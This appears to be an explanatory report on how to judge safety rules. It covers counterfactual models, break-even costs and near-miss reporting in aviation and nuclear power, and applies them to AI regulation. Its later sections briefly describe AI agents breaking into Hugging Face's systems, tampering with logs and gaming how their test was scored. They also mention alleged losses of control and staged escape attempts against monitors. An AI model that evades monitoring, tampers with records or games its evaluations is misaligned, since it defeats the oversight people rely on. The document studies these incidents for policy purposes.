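In that simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2065, the midsummer sun in the northern mid-latitudes burned fair skin in about five minutes instead of 15. DNA-damaging radiation rose by about 550%.

The losses came unevenly. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed roughly constant until about 2053 and had almost disappeared by 2058. A reviewer who checked only that region in 2050 would have found little change in ozone.

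Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect on plants, which grow less under strong ultraviolet radiation and so absorb less carbon dioxide. They estimated that without the Protocol, plants and soils would have held 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, causing an extra 0.5–1.0°C of warming. The range is wide because they used different assumptions about how much the radiation would stunt plants. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C, including 1.7°C from the gases.

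These models are much better at predicting chemistry than at predicting people. Both studies assume that companies would have kept making more CFCs for decades while the ozone layer disappeared. Governments would probably have stepped in long before 2065, and Paul Young said that "we can hope" the world would never have reached the state he simulated. It might be fairer to judge the treaty against a similar one signed 20 years later. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even that delay would have done lasting damage, but much less than in the simulations for 2065.

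The estimate also depends on the assumed growth rate. An earlier study assumed growth of about 7% a year, and chlorine in its simulated stratosphere reached nine parts per billion in about 2002. Chlorine reached that level in about 2019 in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, who acknowledge that nobody can predict how much of the chemicals companies would have made.

### Multiplying probability by cost

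For rare disasters such as banking crises, economists often calculate a rule's expected benefit:

*expected yearly benefit = fall in yearly probability × cost of the event*

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, used this method to assess the stricter rules it proposed after the 2008 financial crisis. Its report *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010) starts from the historical record, in which a typical country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, a yearly probability of 4–5%.

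The cost of a crisis is much less certain, because output can stay low for years. Some studies put the total loss at 20% of one year's output and others at well over 100%. The median was about 60% across all comparable studies, and about 20% among estimates that treated the damage as temporary. If stricter rules cut the yearly probability of a crisis from 5% to 4%, the expected benefit is 0.6% of output a year using the higher median and 0.2% using the lower one. In a country that produces €1 trillion a year, those benefits are €6 billion and €2 billion a year.

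Stricter rules also have a cost, since banks may charge more for loans. The Basel Committee estimated that raising banks' capital by one percentage point of their risk-weighted assets would lower output by 0.09%. Dividing that by the cost of a crisis gives the smallest fall in probability that would make the extra capital worthwhile:

| Assumed cost of a crisis, as a share of yearly output | Yearly benefit of cutting the probability by one point | Fall in probability needed to repay the extra capital |
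|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% of output | 0.45 points |
| 60% | 0.6% of output | 0.15 points |
| 100% | 1.0% of output | 0.09 points |

To justify the same rule, someone who thinks crises are mild therefore needs it to give five times as much protection as someone who thinks they are ruinous. The committee also found it very hard to estimate how much protection capital gives. Its models suggested that the first increases in capital matter most, with a rise from 7% to 8% lowering the probability of a crisis three times as much as a rise from 10% to 11%.

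The committee concluded that there was considerable room to tighten the rules. It was judging its own proposals, but some of its assumptions made them look less worthwhile. For example, it assumed that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers, and it did not count the benefit of milder crises. It also acknowledged that existing studies might overstate the cost of crises.

This method multiplies two uncertain numbers, so its result can look more exact than it is. It works tolerably for banks because many countries have had banking crises. For a disaster that has never happened, the analyst has to guess both numbers.

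### Rewriting past events

In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Gordon Woo, who works on catastrophe risk at the modelling firm RMS, points out that a short record of disasters will often leave out the most extreme ones. He therefore looks for ways in which past events could have ended worse. For example, an analyst might take a storm that did little damage, move its path 50 kilometres towards a city and work out what would have flooded, then add a high tide or a power cut. The analyst keeps the versions that experts find plausible and asks whether existing precautions would have coped.

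The method can reveal a danger that an official would miss by looking only at a dam's own record. In 2022, a Libyan hydrologist pointed out that a 1959 storm would have broken the two dams above the Libyan city of Derna if they had existed then, according to an abstract on Art Boulevard's website. In September 2023, rain from Storm Daniel did break them, and the flood killed thousands of people.

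*Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* extends the method to combinations of natural hazards and human mistakes, for which no databases exist. A reviewer could apply the method to a safety rule by taking a fault that an inspector caught and asking what would have happened if the inspector had been on leave.

The search shows what could happen but not how often. With enough bad luck, any event can end in catastrophe. A scenario that needs five independent coincidences, each with a one-in-ten chance, will follow only about one in 100,000 such events. Analysts of accident precursors try to estimate these probabilities. People also chose Derna as an example afterwards, and nobody keeps a list of similar warnings that came to nothing.

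A search that starts from past events may also miss dangers that have no precedent. *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events* (Woo, 2022) notes that Nassim Taleb, who popularized the term "Black Swan" for disasters that take everyone by surprise, doubted that any such search could find them.

### Working backwards from the cost

If nobody can estimate a rule's benefit, a reviewer can still do a break-even analysis:

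*prevented events needed per year = yearly cost ÷ harm per event*

The European Commission estimated that ending registration of self-exempted AI systems would save €148,500 a year, counting only companies' time. Suppose that a wrongly exempted system, such as hiring software that rejects qualified people, causes €1.5 million of harm (an invented figure). Registration would then pay for itself if it prevented one such case about every ten years. If a government also employed an official at €60,000 a year to check the entries, registration would have to prevent one about every seven years.

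The Commission's estimate for companies' AI literacy duty was €222.75 million. At €1.5 million a case, that duty would have to prevent about 149 cases a year, or almost three a week. The thresholds change with the assumed harm:

| Harm per case | Cases registration must prevent | Cases the literacy duty must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | 1 a year | 1,485 a year |
| €1.5 million | 1 in 10 years | 149 a year |
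| €15 million | 1 in 101 years | 15 a year |

Registration needs very little success to be worthwhile in any of these rows. The calculation doesn't show whether the literacy duty is worthwhile, because well-informed people could disagree about whether training prevents 15 serious mistakes a year across the EU or 1,485.

The Commission assumed that the AI literacy duty cost each firm €1,000 a year. At that cost, a firm would break even if its training prevented one €5,000 mistake every five years. Researchers could test whether training is likely to prevent mistakes that often by training half of a company's staff, planting errors in the output of its AI system and comparing how many the trained and untrained staff catch.

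The total cost is a poor guide because it rises with the number of companies using AI. The European Commission calculated that the saving could reach €1.24 billion if 75% of companies used AI by 2030. The threshold would then rise to about 825 cases a year, but it would still be one case for every 1,500 companies using AI.

A low threshold also doesn't prove that a rule prevents anything, so someone has to explain how the register would stop even one case. Suppose that 5% of the 1,485 companies that the Commission expected to register had wrongly exempted their systems, and authorities used the register to catch one in ten of them. If 2% of the systems they caught would otherwise have caused €1.5 million of harm each, the register would prevent about one case every seven years, which is enough to justify its cost. If authorities caught only one in fifty, it would prevent about one every 34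 years and cost more than it was worth.

American officials used break-even analysis in 2010, when they proposed requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, mainly to stop drivers from backing over people. They expected the cameras to cost $1.9–2.7 billion and put the benefits they could measure at less than $1 billion. They argued that the rule would still be worthwhile if the benefits they could not measure came to $65–79 per vehicle. These included easier parking and sparing parents the experience of running over their own child.

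In *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, Cass Sunstein (2019) argues that the officials should also have estimated upper and lower limits for some of those benefits. In a survey he reports, about 56% of consumers would want at least $300 to accept a car without a camera, while fewer than 6% would accept $50 or less. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the survey probably exaggerates the benefit. But even a quarter of $300 would fall within the officials' range. Sunstein had encouraged the rule when he ran the White House office that reviewed it, so he was also defending his own decision.

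### Which methods suit AI rules

Comparison works best for duties on companies that use AI. From January 2027, for example, employers in Colorado will have to explain certain decisions they made with software. Researchers could compare how often those employers correct mistakes with how often employers in neighbouring states do.

Comparing places with and without a rule works less well for duties on developers. If an auditor in Illinois finds a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, customers in Texas will get the same repaired model. Accidents might then be equally rare in both states, and a reviewer could conclude that the audits had achieved nothing. Critics of the year 2000 computer repairs may have made the same mistake about Italy.

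A model of the whole world without an AI law would be mostly guesswork, because chemists understand ozone better than anyone understands how people will use AI. But developers can apply the same method on a small scale by running a system on identical tasks with and without a particular safeguard and counting the failures.

The European Commission estimated that supervising certain AI systems would take 55 people at its own AI Office but at least 117 if national governments did it, and counted €3.7 million a year as a saving. It could have used the same kind of comparison to estimate how much protection people would lose from its other changes, though with a much wider range.

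AI catastrophes have no long historical record like that of banking crises, so it may be more useful to calculate a break-even probability. If a rule costs €100 million a year and the disaster would cost €1 trillion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one in 10,000. For someone who puts that chance at 1% a year, the rule is justified if it removes at least a hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in a million should oppose the rule on these figures, even if it worked perfectly. The calculation can't establish which of them is right, but it shows that they disagree about the danger, not the cost of compliance.

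Break-even analysis is currently most useful for duties that cost little, such as registration and incident reporting, because they need to prevent only a few cases to justify their cost, and even a sceptic may accept that they could.

### Can a model justify any rule?

Critics can fairly object that an analyst who chooses the assumptions can justify almost anything. Someone who wants stricter bank rules can assume that a crisis costs a year's output, and someone who wants to keep the AI register can assume €15 million of harm per case. Opponents of a rule can likewise assume less harm, and estimates of the rule's burden depend on assumptions too.

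Publishing a range makes this harder, especially if the analyst also gives the value at which the conclusion would change. A reader who knows that the benefits of extra bank capital exceed its costs only if it lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by at least 0.15 percentage points, or 0.45 if crises are mild, can see that the argument is about the size of that reduction.

It also helps to give someone the job of disagreeing. Quiggin argues that officials who questioned the year 2000 repairs risked blame if anything failed, while those who overspent risked almost nothing. He suggests giving sceptics an official role, like the Catholic Church's former "devil's advocate", who argued against candidates for sainthood. In a simplification review, officials may instead be under pressure to repeal rules because they have a savings target to meet, so the sceptic should question the case for repeal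 as well as the case for the rule.

The best protection is for each side to make a prediction before anyone collects evidence. Defenders of the AI register might predict that at least 5% of exemptions are wrong, and agree that inspectors should check 200 at random. If 5% were wrong, inspectors would have about a one in 28,000 chance of finding no mistakes. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. On the earlier assumptions about how many wrong exemptions authorities catch, the register would then prevent at most about one case every 22 years, too few to cover its cost.

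## Counting near misses as evidence

Inspectors who check 200 exemptions from the AI register can treat each wrong one as a warning, without waiting for someone to be harmed. Airlines and nuclear plants have collected similar warnings for decades by recording near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Near misses can help a reviewer choose between the explanations for a clean record. Suppose no boiler has exploded in ten years, but engineers found 40 dangerous cracks during their yearly checks. Then the hazard is real, and the checks are catching at least some of the cracks. If careful engineers found no cracks in 20,000 checks, the hazard is probably small. If caretakers happened to notice cracks that the engineers had missed, the hazard is real but luck prevented the explosions, so the checks need to improve.

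### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake that October, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that the airline did not share the warning outside the company.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. A pilot who reported a mistake would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. The airline pilots' union wanted someone else to receive the reports, and NASA, which cannot punish pilots, started collecting them in 1976.

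NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes (NASA slides, 2016). If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must be unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

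Some careless pilots therefore escape a penalty, but in return officials hear about mistakes that no one else may have seen. For example, a report about confusing markings led Los Angeles airport to enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway.

But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. NASA received about 400 a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how often these reports are filed.

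### From a near miss to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids part of this problem by estimating how close each event came to an accident. It calls an event a precursor if the estimated probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage is high enough. The NRC began this programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Nuclear plants must by law report failures of safety equipment and other specified events. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. A laboratory first discards the reports that meet none of the programme's criteria, which in 2024 was 141 of 165 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). After studying the rest, analysts identified ten precursors, including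 one for which the plant had not issued an event report.

For the detailed analysis, NRC staff use a computer model of the plant that shows which combinations of failures would damage the core. They enter what failed, then calculate the probability that the other failures needed to damage the core would also have happened.

Suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators was broken for 90 days before anyone noticed. To damage the core, the outside power supply would also have had to fail during that time (a 1% chance), the second generator would have had to fail (5%), and the operators would have had to miss their chance to restore power (10%):

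*0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005*

That is five chances in 100,000. With both generators in working order, the probability over the same 90 days would have been about 2.5 in a million, assuming they fail independently. Analysts subtract this normal risk to find how much the fault added.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for counting a fault like this as a precursor at an added core damage probability of one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor significant and reports it to Congress if the probability is at least one in 1,000. The threshold for a precursor can be higher if the reactor had to shut down. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. Analysts put the probability of core damage at six in a million, which was below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so they did not count the fire as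 a precursor.

Because each precursor has a probability, analysts can add them up. Suppose an industry has three precursors in a year, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001:

*expected accidents = 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0012*

If every year were like that one, the industry could expect an accident about once every 830 years. A reviewer can therefore compare the risk in two years even if neither had an accident. A simple count would treat all three events as equal, although the first contributed five-sixths of the risk. The difference can be even greater in real data. Hunter reports that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

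Later experience provides a rough check on the first estimates. Sattison reports that analysts found 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, after plants had begun to make safety changes, the estimate was 0.16. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without severe core damage. The chance of such a record would have been about 1 in 10,000 at the earlier rate and about 53% at the later rate. The later estimate is therefore believable, though the record doesn't prove it.

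### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracks in tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's steel lid. During repairs, one tube came loose. Leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches.

The lining held, so there was no accident to record. Later that year, the plant's owner found that debris could have blocked the system that recirculates cooling water after a leak, and that it could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. If the lid had burst, the equipment meant to cool the reactor might have failed as well.

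NRC (2004) estimated that these faults together had added six chances in 1,000 of core damage in the year before workers discovered the cavity. The agency had also rated each fault separately:

| Fault | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Damaged lid | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Debris that could block recirculation | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Pumps that debris could damage | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
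| All three together | 6 in 1,000 |

An official who looked at the pump problem alone might have considered it minor. The combined figure is uncertain, and it ranged from about two in 1,000 to three in 100 when analysts varied their assumptions one at a time. It is also the estimated chance of core damage, not of a radioactive release, because the concrete containment building was intact.

Even with a six in 1,000 risk of core damage that year, the plant had a 99.4% chance of avoiding it, so its accident record was almost useless as evidence of safety.

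The NRC published the precursor estimate more than two years after the discovery, too late to prevent the danger. In late 2001, NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to limit the owner's costs. At the time, the agency knew what an early shutdown would cost but had not yet learned of the cavity.

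### Counting the wrong warnings

A precursor must be a step towards the accident a rule is meant to prevent. Safety managers have often relied instead on a ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, which the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich published in 1931. Some concluded that preventing minor injuries would also prevent disasters.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. An independent panel found in 2007 that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were well run. But injury rates can fall because workers wear gloves and hold handrails, which does nothing to stop a tower from being overfilled. The Chemical Safety Board identified eight releases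 of flammable vapour from the same stack system between 1994 and 2004, and these would have been a much better warning.

Changes in reporting can also distort a count of precursors. The NRC has changed its criteria and models several times, and Sattison warned against using the programme's reports to judge the overall trend in risk. If a review found more near misses after a new reporting duty, the increase might come only from events that companies had previously not reported.

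### When a near miss makes people feel safer

Even an accurate report of a near miss can mislead its readers. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people judge an event that ended well only by luck. Participants, who included students and NASA staff, rated the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

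In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars when a dust storm might damage it. All participants received data on the chance of failure, and some also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who received the paragraph chose to drive more often.

That choice is sometimes rational, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its designers thought. But Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The experiments used imaginary missions, so they don't show how often real managers make this mistake. They suggest that a reviewer should ask how likely a near miss was to end in disaster, and what prevented it, because people find the words "no damage" reassuring by themselves.

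### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying a route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the Potomac's east bank would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane.

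Officials already had a great deal of data on close encounters. KBIA (2025) reported 15,214 between helicopters and commercial planes from October 2021 to December 2024, during 944,179 flights to and from the airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress that investigators counted 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes near the airport between January 2018 and February 2025 (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

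An automated FAA system also produced 874 reports of possible risks near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers did not classify any of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls. Homendy said the reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. If a helicopter pilot had permission to keep clear of a plane by sight, the two aircraft could come very close without a violation.

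The pattern is easier to see after a crash, and most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not dangerous. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports. But controllers had noticed the danger at this spot long before the collision. After a near miss there in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the route. They later asked for warnings on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used such markings only for hazards on the ground.

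The NTSB listed the failure to review the routes and data regularly as part of the accident's probable cause. Officials could have tried a method like the NRC's. If each of the 348 closest encounters had a one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of ending in a collision, they would have expected about 0.35 collisions over the period. Even a rough estimate would have made it harder to dismiss each encounter on the grounds that nobody had broken a rule.

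### Which AI events companies must report

AI developers have fewer duties to report near misses. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, define reportable events differently:

| Source | What it covers | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Not covered |
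| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control or theft of a model, and some deception by a model | Covered only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| OECD definitions | "Incidents" that cause harm and "hazards" that could plausibly lead to it | Covered as hazards, but with no duty to report |

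The omnibus has delayed the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. A voluntary code from 2025 goes further than the Act by also covering serious cybersecurity breaches.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the wording matters. Nobody died, so most of California's categories would not apply. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might count as deception, but only if they happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could also argue about whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The event would count as at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

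Public data on AI incidents are still poor. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, but took them from a database built largely on news stories, so the count can rise because more people use AI or because journalists pay more attention to it. Anthropic's search of its own tests was more informative because the company reported how many runs it had searched as well as how many were involved in incidents. In 2027, California is due to start publishing yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives.

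In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system closer to aviation's. They want a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body to send reports to all affected developers.

Legal protection for the companies themselves is harder to justify. A company that fears a lawsuit may avoid looking for near misses, but one that could escape any penalty by reporting them would have less reason to prevent them. Aviation's waiver protects individuals who made honest mistakes and excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who reported a faulty test environment without protecting an AI company whose agents had broken into another company's systems.

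### Scoring the 2026 incidents

To treat the Hugging Face attack as a precursor, analysts would first have to specify the disaster it could have led to. Suppose they chose a cyberattack by AI agents that did $1 billion of damage. They would then have to list what else would have had to happen, such as agents reaching a more important target, trying to do damage there, and keeping control until it was too late to stop them. Analysts who study how past events could have ended worse could help with that list, but each step would also need a probability.

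Two reasonable analysts could choose very different numbers:

| Further step | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach a critical target | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| They try to do serious damage | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody stops them in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| All three | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 |

If each of 80 losses of control that California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI had these probabilities of disaster, the first analyst would expect 0.008 disasters and the second would expect two. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove the first analyst right, because even the second analyst's estimate implies a 13% chance of none.

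Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and generators fail, and they know how a reactor's parts work together. No one has a comparable, accepted model of how AI agents fail. The second step is particularly hard to estimate. METR found that the agents at Hugging Face seemed to focus mainly on how their test was scored, but a later AI model might have a different goal. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so analysts can't assume that 1,200 agents would fail independently.

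Researchers could measure some of the probabilities now. If they staged 1,000 escape attempts and a monitoring system missed 50, their initial estimate of its failure rate would be 5%, though real agents might behave differently. The nuclear programme also began with crude models. According to Sattison, it first used one set of diagrams for each of the two main reactor types, with only four kinds of starting event. A rough model of AI risks could help officials decide which incidents to investigate first, even before anyone trusted it to predict how often disasters would happen.

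### Cutting the reports that a review would need

When a government abolishes a reporting duty, it also removes the evidence that could show whether the duty was useful. The next review may find fewer near misses only because companies no longer report them. Other rules also become harder to judge, as in the example of the boiler valve and the crack reports.

Something like this happened on a small scale in the control tower at Reagan airport. Supervisors there sometimes had one controller handle both helicopters and planes, and in 2023 the tower stopped requiring them to log when and why. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were present to split the work. Homendy told Congress that without the log, supervisors were less likely to think about the risk. The log could also have helped officials check how often supervisors combined the jobs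 and whether their reasons were good.

A reporting duty can still be wasteful. NASA has issued 7,436 safety alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278. Researchers also use the reports in studies, and nobody can know beforehand which report will matter, but a critic could say that most reports achieved nothing. A reviewer should find out who reads the reports and what those readers have changed as a result.

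Officials who want to reduce the burden could shorten the form or collect data automatically. They could also require reports from only a random fifth of companies, which would be enough to estimate how often common faults occur. But sampling would work badly for rare, serious faults. In the NRC's data for 2015 to 2024, two near misses accounted for most of the risk. If two such near misses happened at different companies, officials would have a 64% chance of hearing about neither.
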